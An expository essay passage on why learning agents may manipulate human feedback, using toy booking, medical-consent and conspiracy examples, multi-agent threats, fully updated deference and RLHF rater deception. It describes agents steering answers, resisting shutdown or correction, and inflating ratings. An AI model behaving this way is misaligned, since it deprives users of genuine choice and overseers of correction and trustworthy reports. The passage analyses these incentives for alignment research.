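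Everitt and colleagues conclude that a direct learner's only incentive regarding feedback is to make it more informative, but this depends on feedback not affecting later states of the world. A cancellation does affect them, so the causal diagram needs an extra arrow from her feedback to the room she ends up with. What the assistant says to her can then affect the reward through her decision, without any later choice by the assistant. The conclusion therefore no longer holds, and the assistant may have an incentive unrelated to learning to influence her decision.

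### Talking someone out of a mistake

Suppose the assistant has reserved a seaside room and is sure the room is worth 10 to the traveller. She can cancel until Friday, and having no room is worth 0. The assistant thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that she will cancel by mistake, perhaps because she misreads the price. If it leaves the decision to her, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. If it talks her out of cancelling, the value is 10. The assistant therefore gains 1 by influencing her feedback, even though its beliefs about the reward don't change. Conservation of expected evidence can't prevent this, because it constrains only beliefs.

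Enough uncertainty can remove the incentive. The last column of the table assumes a 20 per cent chance that the room is worth −10 to her, because she would hate the nightclub next door. She decides wrongly about a room, whether it is good or bad, 10 per cent of the time, or 2 per cent if the assistant explains the room accurately.

| What the assistant does | It is sure the room is worth 10 | It sees a 20% chance that the room is worth −10 |
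|---|---|---|
| Leaves the decision to her | 9 | 7 |
| Explains the room accurately | 9.8 | 7.8 |
| Makes sure she never cancels | 10 | 6 |

The uncertain assistant does best by explaining the room, because it wants her to cancel if the room is bad. The assistant that is sure also gains by explaining the room, but it gains more from any trick that always works. An assistant that can only leave her alone or prevent her from cancelling will prevent her whenever it puts the chance of a bad room below 10 per cent. If a bad room would be worth −100, that threshold falls to about 1 per cent.

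If the assistant is right about the room, the trick benefits her, at least by the payoffs in the table. But it might be confident and wrong, and her power to cancel was supposed to protect her in that case. She may also object to being tricked, which the table leaves out.

Designers could instead make the agent ignore that people can stop it. Everitt and colleagues describe work by Laurent Orseau and Armstrong on agents that plan as if interruptions had no effect on what they do later. An assistant built this way would value the plan at 10 whatever she decided, so it would gain nothing by talking her out of cancelling, but also nothing by explaining the room to her or choosing one with a refundable deposit in case she cancels.

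### When a "yes" changes the reward

A cancellation changes which outcome the traveller gets, but it doesn't change how good each outcome is. Some answers do both. An operation may be right if the patient consents to it and wrong if she refuses, even if the medical result would be the same. Armstrong used this case in his exchange with Shah about rigging. To a first approximation, the reward is

R = I(she consents) × R_operation + I(she does not consent) × R_no operation

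This has the same form as the conditional reward that made the booking agent press travellers to say "seaside". That reward was a design error, but in the medical case it expresses a rule that most people accept. An agent that tries to get a "yes" is therefore doing what its designers intended, even though its behaviour looks like rigging from the outside.

Suppose the operation is worth 10 to a patient who consents, and leaving her untreated is worth 4. She agrees 60 per cent of the time if the agent simply asks, 70 per cent if it explains the evidence, and 95 per cent if it exaggerates the danger of waiting. If every "yes" counts as consent, these approaches are worth 7.6, 8.2 and 9.7 on average, so the agent exaggerates. If only an accurately informed "yes" counts, exaggerating is worth only 4, because the agent can't properly operate without valid consent. The agent then does best by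 explaining the evidence.

The agent's behaviour therefore depends on how the reward defines consent. Armstrong considers the fundamental problem to be specifying which ways of convincing a person are acceptable and when her consent is genuine. Uncertainty about this helps if the designers give the agent the right definitions to consider. If operating because of an invalid "yes" is worth −20, the agent exaggerates only if it is at least 95 per cent sure that the resulting "yes" counts. An agent that has never considered that consent could be invalid is in effect 100 per cent sure.

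### Strawberries and heroin

In another of Armstrong's examples, a person feels sick at the thought of eating strawberries and correctly says that she wouldn't enjoy them. An AI knows that if she tried them a few times, they would become her favourite food. It persuades her to try some, and she comes to love them. Most people would find this acceptable. But if we replace the strawberries with heroin and the persuasion with force, it becomes something the AI must never do, although in both cases the person ends up wanting something she had refused.

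Forbidding the AI to change anyone's tastes would not solve the problem, because it would then have to stop people from learning about new foods, or even about how tastes develop, an outcome Armstrong also rejects. He adds that a very persuasive AI might barely distinguish arguing from forcing. Designers would have to supply that distinction by building human judgements into the AI's assumptions about how behaviour reveals preferences.

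One way to fit the strawberries into an assistance game is to say that her preferences never changed and she only discovered them. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) drops Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' assumption that the human knows the reward from the start. It studies a robot that helps someone who is still learning what she likes, such as a person trying different ways to organise her desk. In each round she experiences a reward and tells the robot which option she wants next. If the robot assumes that she already knows what is best for her, it infers the wrong preferences. If it models how she learns and influences that process, they can do better together than she would alone.

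This works well for desks and probably for strawberries. But an addict's new craving could also be interpreted as a discovery about what she liked all along, so the designers still have to decide which changes count as discoveries. Shah had conceded that assistance games don't come close to solving this problem.

### Which version of a person should the AI serve?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the problem a formal model. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model in which an agent's actions move the world from one state to another and each step earns a reward. Their version, the dynamic reward Markov decision process or DR-MDP, has five parts:

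- a set of states of the world, S
- a set of states the person's mind could be in, Θ
- a set of actions for the AI, A
- a transition rule, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability that action a leads to the new world state s′ and the new state of mind θ′
- a reward function R_θ for each state of mind θ

The state of mind θ covers anything that affects how the person judges the AI's actions, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Any version of the person can judge any step, so Bob today can have an opinion about how an AI should treat him after he has changed. A situation is "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is best according to the reward functions of all the versions he could become.

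In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him the theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state.

| How Bob rates each step | The AI does nothing | The AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Bob the conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the AI maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 30. Showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 at the first step, while he still objects, and 100 at each of the next two, once he believes them. The total is 100, so the AI converts him. Converting him would earn 300 if the final Bob rated all three steps, but −300 if the initial Bob did, in which case the AI would leave him alone.

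Letting the initial person decide matches Russell's stipulation that an agent should maximise the human's original reward function. A paper he co-wrote with Carroll and colleagues shows two problems with that approach. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the designers learn his reward function, the AI will keep him one, and will convert him again if he drifts away. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Serving the initial person can also change him for the worse. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a character named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves the initial Derek pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although he rates every later step at −10.

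The paper compares eight objectives that designers might choose. The table shows what each objective leads the AI to do to Bob, who starts in his natural state, and to Derek, who starts with his ambition.

| Objective | Whose judgement of each step counts | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as he is at that step | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | The person as he ends up | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry |
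| Initial reward | The person as he was at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Natural shifts | The person as he would have been at that step without the AI | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Constrained real-time | The person as he is at that step, but the AI must not alter how he develops | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic | The person as he is now, ignoring all later steps | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
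| Privileged | One version of the person that the designers pick | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | Every version he could become | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

ParetoUD, their own proposal, allows a policy only if every possible version of the person rates it at least as highly as having the AI do nothing. Among these policies, it selects one that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another. This protects every version of Bob from harm, but it also lets any one of them veto a policy. The constrained objective, also their own, is cautious for a different reason, because it forbids any influence on how the person develops. In most of their examples, it counts only doing nothing as optimal.

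Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either permit undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their examples are deliberately small, so they prove that each objective can fail but don't show how often it would. The privileged objective works if the designers pick the right version of the person, but a general rule was supposed to make that judgement unnecessary.

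Limiting how far ahead the AI plans isn't a reliable solution either. An AI that plans only two steps ahead has no incentive to convert Bob, because converting him yields −100 + 100 = 0, less than the 20 it gets from doing nothing. But clickbait raises reward immediately, and the resulting loss of trust affects the AI's choice only if it plans further ahead. Carroll and colleagues also consider a person who can change once, permanently. They prove that an AI maximising real-time reward over a long enough period will always change her if it can get higher average ratings from her afterwards than it ever could before the change.

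### Two cases with the same numbers

A better formula may not solve the problem, as another example shows. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want now but will want once she has more energy. The states, actions and ratings are exactly the same as Bob's. Anyone who thinks the AI should nudge Diana but leave Bob alone therefore needs a rule that uses more than this information. Armstrong's strawberries and heroin raise the same difficulty. Carroll and colleagues don't claim that nudging Diana is clearly right, since she may be entitled to be left alone.

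A critic could reply that the numbers are wrong, because natural Bob would rate the first step far below −100 if he knew that the change would last for years. Carroll and colleagues answer that the converted Bob could then raise his ratings in response, and neither version of Bob would have a reason to stop adjusting them. They accept that fuller information might distinguish the two cases, but doubt that designers could get all of it from people in the form of rewards.

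Another reply is to treat a person's tastes as part of the state of the world, so that one fixed reward function covers all of them. For the booking assistant, that reward might be 10 whenever the traveller gets the seaside and wants it at the time. But the assistant can earn this reward by sending beach photographs to someone who loves the mountains until they want the seaside. Carroll and colleagues point out that this amounts to choosing the real-time objective.

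Uncertainty about the true reward does little to help when an AI can change what people want. Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI already knows the reward function of every version of the person and how its actions will change her, and the objectives they examine still fail. An agent can be uncertain about the true reward only if something determines which reward is the true one. For a traveller whose tastes may change, the designers have to decide whether the true reward is what she wants now, what she will want later, or some combination.

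### When asking changes the answer

Carroll and colleagues suggest that a richer model could let people express meta-preferences, which are preferences about how their own preferences change. Bob could then object to the conversion itself. Kanwal and Tran (2026) develop this approach in *Constructive Alignment*. They argue that designers should govern how an AI influences people's preferences, so that the changes are coherent, rest on accurate beliefs, stay within limits that prevent manipulation, and are ones people endorse on reflection.

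Endorsement is hard to use as a test because an AI can influence that too. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant instead soothes her worries about her health, and she ends up happily eating fast food. She endorses what the assistant did, though she would have been horrified by it at the start.

Kanwal and Tran also review evidence that even an ordinary question can shape a preference. People favour a medical treatment more when its description gives survival rates instead of the equivalent death rates. After choosing between two options, people often come to value the chosen one more, especially if their initial preference was weak. If an assistant's question changes a person's preference in this way, conservation of expected evidence no longer limits where the assistant can steer its own beliefs.

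Suppose a quarter of travellers firmly want the sea, a quarter firmly want the mountains, and the rest come to want whichever the assistant mentions first. All of them answer truthfully. Travellers who want the sea value it at 10, and those who want the mountains value them at 4. If the assistant mentions the sea first, 75 per cent of travellers want the sea and the average reward is 8.5. If it mentions the mountains first, the average is 5.5. An assistant that knows this will always mention the sea first. It tells no lies, and every traveller gets the trip she wanted when she answered.

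Most people would probably not mind this, and the assistant has to mention one of the places first. It could choose the order at random, for an average reward of 7, but each undecided traveller would still come to want whichever place she heard about first. A limit on the assistant's influence therefore can't be zero. Designers would have to decide how much influence is acceptable, and in this case whether an extra 1.5 points of reward justifies always steering undecided people the same way.

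### Other people's feedback

*Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) suggests that an AI serving a group might have another incentive to manipulate what people want, because less diverse preferences may be easier to satisfy. For example, an assistant might be booking one house for four friends, two of whom want the sea. A seaside house is worth 10 to each of those two, or 20 in total. If the assistant persuades the other two to want the sea as well, the total rises to 40, judged by their new tastes.

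In that case, the assistant at least serves everyone it influences. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, consider people outside the agent's own assistance game. Suppose one seaside room is left, and another guest's assistant will take it if she says "seaside", as she does half the time. If that room is worth 10 to the agent's user and any other room is worth 0, the agent's expected reward is 5 if it leaves the other guest alone and 10 if it gets her to say "mountains". Her assistant then learns the wrong reward, but the agent has no incentive to avoid this because its reward doesn't include her interests.

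Their example is a hypothetical pandemic in which two people each have an AI assistant. The people say which of two vaccines they prefer, and the assistants then make either 90 doses of one type or 50 of each. Each person's reward is

R = θ × (doses of type 1) + (1 − θ) × (doses of type 2)

where θ, which only she knows, is the weight that she gives to type 1. One assistant can threaten to destroy all the vaccines, and the best response of the person on the other team is to give in and stop giving truthful feedback. The threat is aimed at a human, but its purpose is to change what her assistant learns and therefore does.

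Ward and colleagues propose that designers give each agent a "shared value prior", an assumption that all the people involved want similar things. What the other person says is then evidence about the agent's own reward, and a threat would destroy that evidence. In the example, the two values of θ are assumed to differ by less than 1/18. This number comes from comparing the two production plans. Fifty doses of each type are always worth 50, while 90 of type 1 are worth 90θ, which is more than 50 only if θ is above 5/9, or 1/18 more than 1/2.

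| Weight θ that the agent's own user gives to type 1 | 90 doses of type 1 | 50 doses of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 81 | 50 |
| 0.60 | 54 | 50 |
| 0.52 | 46.8 | 50 |

Suppose the agent's user says that she prefers type 1. Her θ is then above 1/2, but the agent doesn't know by how much. If the other person prefers type 2, that person's θ is below 1/2. Since the two values differ by less than 1/18, the user's θ must be less than 1/2 + 1/18 = 5/9, so the agent should make 50 of each. The agent could not have learned this from its user's answer alone, so it does better to listen to the other person than to threaten her.

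The shared value prior protects the person only if listening to her is worth more to the agent than controlling what she says. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be, and that the assumption of a shared prior may be false. Some manipulation is also informative, because whether a person gives in to a threat reveals something about her preferences. An agent that values this information highly might even interrogate her to get more.

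Ward (2022), in an informal account with the same title, adds that manipulation by one agent can make feedback less useful to every other agent. If a manipulator can control what people do, and its choice doesn't depend on their preferences, nobody can learn anything about those preferences from their behaviour. An observer who only suspects manipulation also learns less. Suppose the booking assistant thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a rival has already made the traveller say "seaside" whatever she wants. Without that suspicion, hearing "seaside" would have raised its belief that she wants the sea from 50 to 90 per cent. With it, the belief rises only to 67 per cent, even if no rival has ever contacted her.

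Shah commented on Ward's account that the shared value prior is at best a temporary solution, because once the agent has learned all it can about its own reward from the other person's behaviour, it can start manipulating her. He was also wary of giving agents an assumption that might be false for a temporary benefit. Ward accepted both points and wasn't sure he endorsed the prior, but thought designers should look for assumptions like it that encourage agents to cooperate. He suggested keeping agents uncertain for longer, for example by modelling people's preferences as changing over time. That would give an agent more to learn, but its designers would again have to decide which of a person's changing preferences it should serve.

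## What remains once the agent has learned all it can

Shah objected to the shared value prior because an agent can start manipulating people once it has nothing more to learn from them. The agent could also start manipulating the person it serves. An uncertain agent keeps her feedback honest because honest feedback helps it choose, but that feedback helps less as the agent learns. Yudkowsky describes this problem in the Arbital article *Problem of fully updated deference*, where "fully updated" means that the agent has learned everything it can about what people want.

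### How the reason to ask shrinks

In the first hotel case, Rob believed the booking was worth between -40 and 60 to Alice, and gained 8 by letting her decide. Suppose Rob then reads her old reviews, which narrow the range but leave the average at 10.

| Rob's belief about the hotel | Incentive to defer | Error rate above which deferring no longer pays |
|---|---|---|
| From -40 to 60 | 8 | 31% |
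| From -20 to 40 | 3.3 | 20% |
| From -5 to 25 | 0.42 | 3.8% |
| From 0 to 20 | 0 | 0% |

The incentive falls much faster than the uncertainty. Between the first row and the third, the range shrinks to less than a third of its width, but the incentive falls by a factor of 19, because a bad booking becomes both less likely and less harmful. If answering takes up 0.5 of Alice's time, Rob asks her in the first two rows and books without asking in the last two. Rob does the same with an error rate of 5 per cent. In the last row, Rob is still uncertain how much the hotel is worth to Alice but is certain that she would say yes.

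So far Rob only stops listening. It gains a motive to corrupt her feedback if the feedback also takes effect, as a cancellation does. In the earlier example, the traveller values the seaside at 10 or the mountains at 4, and answers a plain question correctly 90 per cent of the time. If the hotel company books whatever she says, the assistant can't overrule her afterwards.

| Assistant's belief that she wants the sea | Expected reward if she answers freely | Expected reward if it forces "seaside" | Gain from forcing |
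|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.3 | 5 | -1.3 |
| 80% | 7.92 | 8 | 0.08 |
| 95% | 8.73 | 9.5 | 0.77 |
| 100% | 9 | 10 | 1 |

The assistant starts to gain from forcing her answer when it is about 78 per cent sure. Its goal and its honesty in reasoning stay the same across the rows, and only the amount it has learned increases.

### Why it may resist before it has finished learning

An agent that can foresee this point may act on it early. In Arbital's example, an AI considers three rewards equally likely and starts to pursue the first. When its programmers move towards the off switch, it infers that the first reward is wrong and assigns a probability of 50 per cent to each of the other two. Suppose it can achieve 100 by pursuing the true reward, 0 by pursuing a false one, and 50 by a compromise between the two that remain. People left to themselves would achieve 70, since they know what they want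 but are less capable.

| What the AI does | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Keeps pursuing the first reward | 0 |
| Switches to the second or the third | 50 |
| Pursues a compromise between them | 50 |
| Shuts down and leaves the matter to people | 70 |
| Avoids shutdown, studies people until it can pick the true reward 90% of the time, then pursues it | 90 |

Without the last row, the AI shuts down willingly, the result Russell's group hoped for. With that row, the AI stays on as long as it expects to identify the true reward more than 70 per cent of the time. It needs to know only that staying on will look better whichever reward it settles on. Because it doesn't need to know which reward that will be, its foresight is compatible with conservation of expected evidence.

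Arbital lists the pressures on an AI whose reward differs from what people value: to prevent them from changing it, to avoid shutdown, and to deceive them about what it is pursuing. Deceiving people manipulates their feedback, since they have no reason to object if they believe that everything is going well.

Russell rejected the argument in an exchange with Yudkowsky that appears in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022; CHAI is Russell's research centre at Berkeley). He replied that "do nothing and keep observing" is itself a plan, so the off-switch result applies to it. The AI should propose the plan and let people decide, unless it already knows what they will say. He saw no problem with continued observation if it is guaranteed to be harmless, but said that otherwise the AI has a reason to ask.

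That reply is correct for people who know the AI's true reward and act on it. By the figures above, such people would let the AI stay on, because 90 is more than 70. If the programmers still press the switch, either they are making a mistake or none of the AI's candidate rewards is the true one. An AI with a good prior would take the second possibility seriously. Suppose it had given a probability of 1 per cent to some fourth reward, under which people would certainly want it off. Suppose it also expected that, under the other rewards, people would press by mistake 1 per cent of the time. One press would raise the probability of the fourth reward to about 50 per cent. If the AI had given that reward a probability of zero, no number of presses would raise it.

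Defenders of assistance games conclude that fully updated deference is a weak objection because it combines two separate questions. They argue that if the AI is right that shutdown would be bad by the human's own standards, resisting does not harm her by those standards. If it is wrong, the cause is a misspecified prior or observation model, which is what critics should object to. Russell objected similarly to the example, which he thought could arise only if designers had ruled out every sensible reward in advance.

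The defence diagnoses the problem correctly, but accepting it means giving up much of what designers wanted from uncertainty. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* says that the researchers who proposed corrigibility in 2014 wanted AIs that would cooperate with their programmers even before they were perfectly aligned, so that the programmers could recover from mistakes in what the AIs had learned. If uncertainty keeps an AI correctable only when its learning procedure would reach the right answer with unlimited data, designers still have to find such a procedure, and the off switch protects them least if they fail.

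Russell answers that finding the procedure is easier than it sounds. A person who can't guess the square root of a trillion-digit number can still write down a method for calculating it and prove that the method works. Similarly, a rule for learning preferences may be far easier to get right than a list of the preferences themselves. Yudkowsky accepted that the rule is almost certainly simpler, but argued that if the rule is wrong, the AI won't let anybody correct it either.

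An AI can have an incentive to resist correction while it is still as uncertain as it could be about the reward. If the assistant that wrongly believes pressed answers are 90 per cent accurate has no way to get plain ones, it expects to earn 6.3. Its designers offer to repair its observation model so that it ignores pressed answers. By its present model, it would then earn only 5. In reality it earns 5 with or without the repair. But it would give up as much as 1.3 to avoid the repair, because it is sure of how accurate pressed answers are, even though it still thinks the traveller is equally likely to want the sea or the mountains.

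### Settling on the right reward or the wrong one

Whether it matters that a fully updated agent stops deferring depends on what it has come to believe. In a comment on the forum post *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* (michaelcohen, 2023), Shah says he doesn't find the worry about fully updated deference very compelling. His own doubts are that designers can't easily guarantee a prior that includes the truth, and that they have to choose the likelihood, which connects observations to rewards, rather than look it up. If somebody solved both problems, he would be content with an AI that maximised expected reward, even though it would prevent people from shutting it down. He calls such a system "aligned but not corrigible".

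The booking case shows why the two outcomes are hard to tell apart. Suppose the assistant is now certain that the traveller wants the sea, and her answer is still binding.

| | Assistant's own estimate | True reward if she wants the sea | True reward if she wants the mountains |
|---|---|---|---|
| She answers freely | 9 | 9 | 3.6 |
| It forces "seaside" | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The assistant makes the same calculation and applies the same pressure whether it is right or wrong. She gains 1 if it is right, provided she doesn't mind the pressure, and loses 3.6 if it is wrong. Designers who are less than 78 per cent sure that the assistant has learned correctly would therefore want her to answer freely, and they can easily be that unsure even when the assistant is certain.

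Astral Codex Ten illustrates the bad outcome with an AI that is determined to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. When people try to shut it down, it asks them their favourite colour, they answer "red", and it goes ahead with red paperclips. The AI has a reason to get an honest answer about colour, since forcing people to say "blue" would teach it nothing. It has no such reason to respect their horror at the paperclips, because it is already certain that it should make them. Uncertainty therefore leads an agent to protect feedback only on the questions that its designers left open.

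Nobody expects a mistake as crude as this one, and Russell argued that a small mistake would be tolerable. If the AI pursues a reward that gives people 99.9 per cent of what they could have had, they are probably still much better off than if they had relied on their own efforts. Shah likewise remarks that a household robot needn't find the best cleaning schedule as long as it cleans fairly regularly. Yudkowsky replied that for any learning rule anybody currently knows how to state, the average of the rewards left at the end would be so far from human values that maximising it would destroy them.

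Neither gave evidence about how large the error would be, and Skalse and Abate's worst-case results give some reason to doubt that it would be small. Its size also affects how an agent would behave. Arbital allows that an AI whose reward differs only slightly from people's may avoid a conflict, because it would lose more by fighting them than the difference is worth. According to Astral Codex Ten, the two men's disagreement is about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. Carey gives one way this could happen. If the agent's reward function contains an error, more evidence doesn't bring its posterior any closer to the truth.

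### Uncertainty that never goes away

Even unlimited evidence might leave the agent unsure which reward is true, because several rewards often explain a person's behaviour equally well. One might hope that this permanent uncertainty would make the agent defer to people forever.

An agent that expects no further evidence acts on the average of the rewards it still considers possible, however uncertain it remains. The booking assistant would do this if it could never hear from the traveller. Arbital and michaelcohen both make this point, and michaelcohen recommends that researchers think about how much information an agent expects to gain instead of how uncertain it is. The expected gain measures how far the agent's beliefs are likely to move from its present ones. The booking assistant is at 50 per cent before either kind of question, but it expects to gain about half a bit of information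 from a plain question and none from one that forces the answer.

Permanent uncertainty can even strengthen the motive to interfere. Suppose the assistant remains at 50 per cent and believes that the traveller's answers are no better than a coin toss. If her answer is binding, she is equally likely to get the sea or the mountains, which is worth 3.5 on average. If the assistant forces her to answer "seaside", the average is 5. The assistant therefore gains 1.5 from forcing her answer, compared with 1 if it were certain of the sea.

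Expecting to learn something from her answer isn't quite enough to protect it either. When the assistant is 80 per cent sure that she prefers the sea, a plain answer would still give it about a third of a bit of information, but nothing she could say would change which room it prefers. Her answer is protected only while it might improve the decision by enough to justify asking. Yudkowsky similarly described learning as ending when further evidence is worth less than the effort of collecting it, which can happen long before the agent is certain.

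It is unclear how soon an agent will have learned all it can. michaelcohen wrote that the expected information gain goes to zero "pretty fast". Shah objected that the theorem behind this remark describes only what happens in the limit. michaelcohen agreed that it didn't show the speed, but he believed a stronger result held. The speed matters because if an agent would need decades to run out of useful questions, researchers would have decades to improve its model of people before it stopped deferring.

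Arbital points out that if designers made an AI believe it can't learn the true reward by watching people, they would undermine its reason for deferring to them. The AI in the example shuts down only because it expects people to act in ways that score well on the true reward, whichever that is. People have an advantage that would justify deferring to them only if their behaviour depends on the true reward, and if it does, the AI can learn about the reward by watching them.

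Uncertainty is more useful when it renews. If the traveller's wishes vary from one holiday to the next, and nothing in her past predicts them, the assistant starts each trip at 50 per cent and her plain answer is worth 1.3 every time. Many everyday requests are like this. This uncertainty protects her choice of destination indefinitely, but not her objections to anything the assistant considers settled, such as how to interpret her answers.

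Arbital suggests that the AI would need a stranger kind of doubt, in which it expects its own reasoning about the reward to go wrong even after allowing for that expectation. Its closest model is Death in Damascus, a puzzle from decision theory. A man must choose between staying in Damascus and fleeing to Aleppo, and Death, who predicts people very well, has told him that he will die in whichever city he chooses. An AI with a similar belief about its own conclusions might see shutting down as its best choice. The difficulty is explaining why the AI wouldn't learn from people's alarm, correct its beliefs and then trust them. Arbital offers this as a direction for research and doesn't construct such an agent.

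### Ranking obedience above the task

Nayebi does not rely on uncertainty to make the agent defer. He starts with a negative result about agents that maximise the discounted sum of a single reward. He supposes that such an agent can switch itself off and earn 0 from then on, or rewire its reward so that every later reward is a constant more than twice as large as any it could properly earn. He also assumes that the reward is mistakenly positive in some states that people would consider catastrophic. No single reward can then make the agent meet all five of the usual conditions for corrigibility in every such environment. The conditions are that the agent shuts down when asked, doesn't prevent people from asking, doesn't try to cause its own shutdown, builds only successors that also obey, and otherwise pursues its task.

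If behaving properly earns a reward of at most 1 per step and the agent discounts future rewards by 10 per cent per step, behaving properly is worth at most 10 in total. Rewiring its reward to a constant 2.1 per step is worth 21, so the agent rewires. It also avoids the off switch whenever continuing is worth more than 0.

The part about rewiring assumes that the agent counts a rewritten reward as real, so it applies to an agent that treats feedback as its score, but not to one in an assistance game. The part about shutdown does apply to a fully updated agent, because that agent expects continuing to be worth more than 0 and expects to learn nothing from being told to stop.

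Nayebi's alternative gives the agent five separate objectives and ranks them by weight. The weights below are one set that meets his conditions when a hotel is worth between -60 and 60 and the mildest penalty for lack of caution is 0.5.

| Objective | How it scores the agent | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | 1 for waiting for the human's decision, -1 for acting alone or switching itself off | 500 |
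| Access to the switch | A penalty of up to 1 for changing the chance that the switch works | 350 |
| Truthfulness | 1 if all its messages are true, -1 if any is false | 300 |
| Caution | A penalty of up to 1 for changing what other goals could still achieve | 250 |
| The task | The value of the hotel | 1 |

On the first objective, waiting scores 1,000 more than acting alone. By waiting, the agent could lose at most 600 on truthfulness, 250 on caution and 120 on the task, or 970 in total. It therefore waits whether it has no idea what the hotel is worth or is certain the hotel is worth 60. Learning more can't erode this margin the way it eroded the incentives in the earlier tables.

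The five objectives still add up to a single number, so separating them doesn't by itself explain why this agent behaves better. It behaves better because most of the weight is on its own conduct and very little is on results. The basic theorem also covers a single round in which the agent can act, wait or switch itself off, and rewiring isn't one of its options.

Nayebi proves that obedience doesn't guarantee a good result. If the agent's plan is worth -2, switching off is worth -1 and the human always says yes, a perfectly corrigible agent will carry out the plan and produce -2. To show that people benefit, he assumes that the human is vigilant, meaning she switches the agent off whenever its plan looks worse than nothing given what she knows. He also assumes that switching off does no harm on average.

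Developers would also have to train the objectives, and trained objectives contain errors. Nayebi shows that the chance of failure grows in proportion to the largest error in any possible history, not the average error. With the weights above, keeping his bound on failure below 1 per cent requires the agent's total score to be accurate to within about 0.01 in every history, even if it plans perfectly. Mistaking a single lie for a truth would create an error of 600. Wider gaps between the weights and the task would relax this requirement somewhat. Designers who doubted that they could specify people's preferences correctly would now have to do so for obedience and honesty, which is probably a smaller problem but not a trivial one.

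His extension to many rounds has a further condition. Increasing the weights is enough to satisfy it only if the agent values each round less than half as much as the one before. For an agent that plans further ahead, he suggests capping the rewards.

An agent that waits for approval at every step is also much less useful. Carey raised this objection to a related design, in which the agent defers whenever its actions could affect the chance of shutdown, and argued that such deference defeats the purpose of giving the system any autonomy.

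The ranking doesn't fully protect the human's answer either. In the proof, once the agent is waiting, truthful and cautious, it chooses the permitted message with the best expected result on the task, given how the human is likely to respond. Suppose Rob is certain that the hotel is worth 20 to Alice. If it describes the hotel fully, including the nightclub next door, she approves 80 per cent of the time, and the expected value is 16. If it leaves out the nightclub, she always approves, and the expected value is 20. Both descriptions are true, so Rob leaves the nightclub out, unless the designers wrote the caution objective to penalise the omission.

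## What trained systems do with feedback

The agents in the theorems assign probabilities to possible rewards and use those probabilities to plan. Most chatbots aren't built this way, so we need to know what a chatbot's training rewarded before an experiment on it can count for or against the claim about uncertain agents.

### How training on ratings works

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, describe a standard training pipeline with three stages: pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference training. When developers use RLHF for preference training, the whole process has four steps:

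1. Developers pretrain a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing.
2. They fine-tune it on selected examples of instructions and good responses.
3. People compare pairs of the model's answers, and developers fit a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer people will prefer.
4. Developers train the language model, now called the policy, to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

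The third step usually relies on the Boltzmann formula for two options:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(-β × (score of A - score of B)))

When β is 1 and people prefer answer A to answer B 73 per cent of the time, A's fitted score is 1 higher than B's. In the fourth step, developers either keep the reward model fixed or update it separately with new ratings. The policy is the actor in Shah's terms, and it is trained to maximize the score rather than an average over hypotheses about what people want.

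A language model may still represent uncertainty about what a user wants, but this training encourages it to act on that uncertainty only when doing so raises the score. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that raters usually judge single responses, which discourages the model from asking clarifying questions.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes three rewards: what the developers really want, such as a correct answer; what human raters with limited time approve of; and what the reward model predicts they will approve of. An agent in an assistance game maximises the first, while RLHF maximises the third. Experiments on RLHF can therefore show what happens when feedback is used as a score to maximise, but not whether an agent that treats feedback as evidence of what the developers want would behave the same way.

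### When raters see only part of what happened

The reward model can be wrong even with unlimited ratings. *When Your AI Deceives You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who see only a log of what an agent did. The raters infer what happened and rate the agent by how good they think the result was. Standard RLHF treats the ratings as if the raters had seen everything, so the reward model learns to score how good the log looks.

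In one example, an agent has installed the programming language Python and may then install NumPy, a package for numerical work. Suppose the installation succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and a success is worth 5 and a failure -1. By default the log records only failures, so a successful installation leaves the same log as not trying. The agent can also produce a long log that proves its success, but the user doesn't want to read it, which lowers the value of a success to 4. The last two columns show the average rating, which depends on how likely raters think it is that NumPy was installed when the log doesn't mention it.

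| What the agent does | True reward | Rating if they think success 30% likely | Rating if they think success 70% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs NumPy with the default log | 3.8 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| Installs NumPy with the long log | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Stops without trying | 0 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The default log is best for the user, but the agent never chooses it. If the raters are sceptical, the agent produces the long log to impress them, which Lang and colleagues call overjustification. If the raters are optimistic, the agent does nothing and gets credit for work it hasn't done. This second case is deceptive inflation, in which the agent makes raters overestimate its results more than the best policy would, while looking at least as good to them.

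Lang and colleagues prove that if the policy RLHF favours in their model is worse than the best policy, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. They assume that each course of events always produces the same log.

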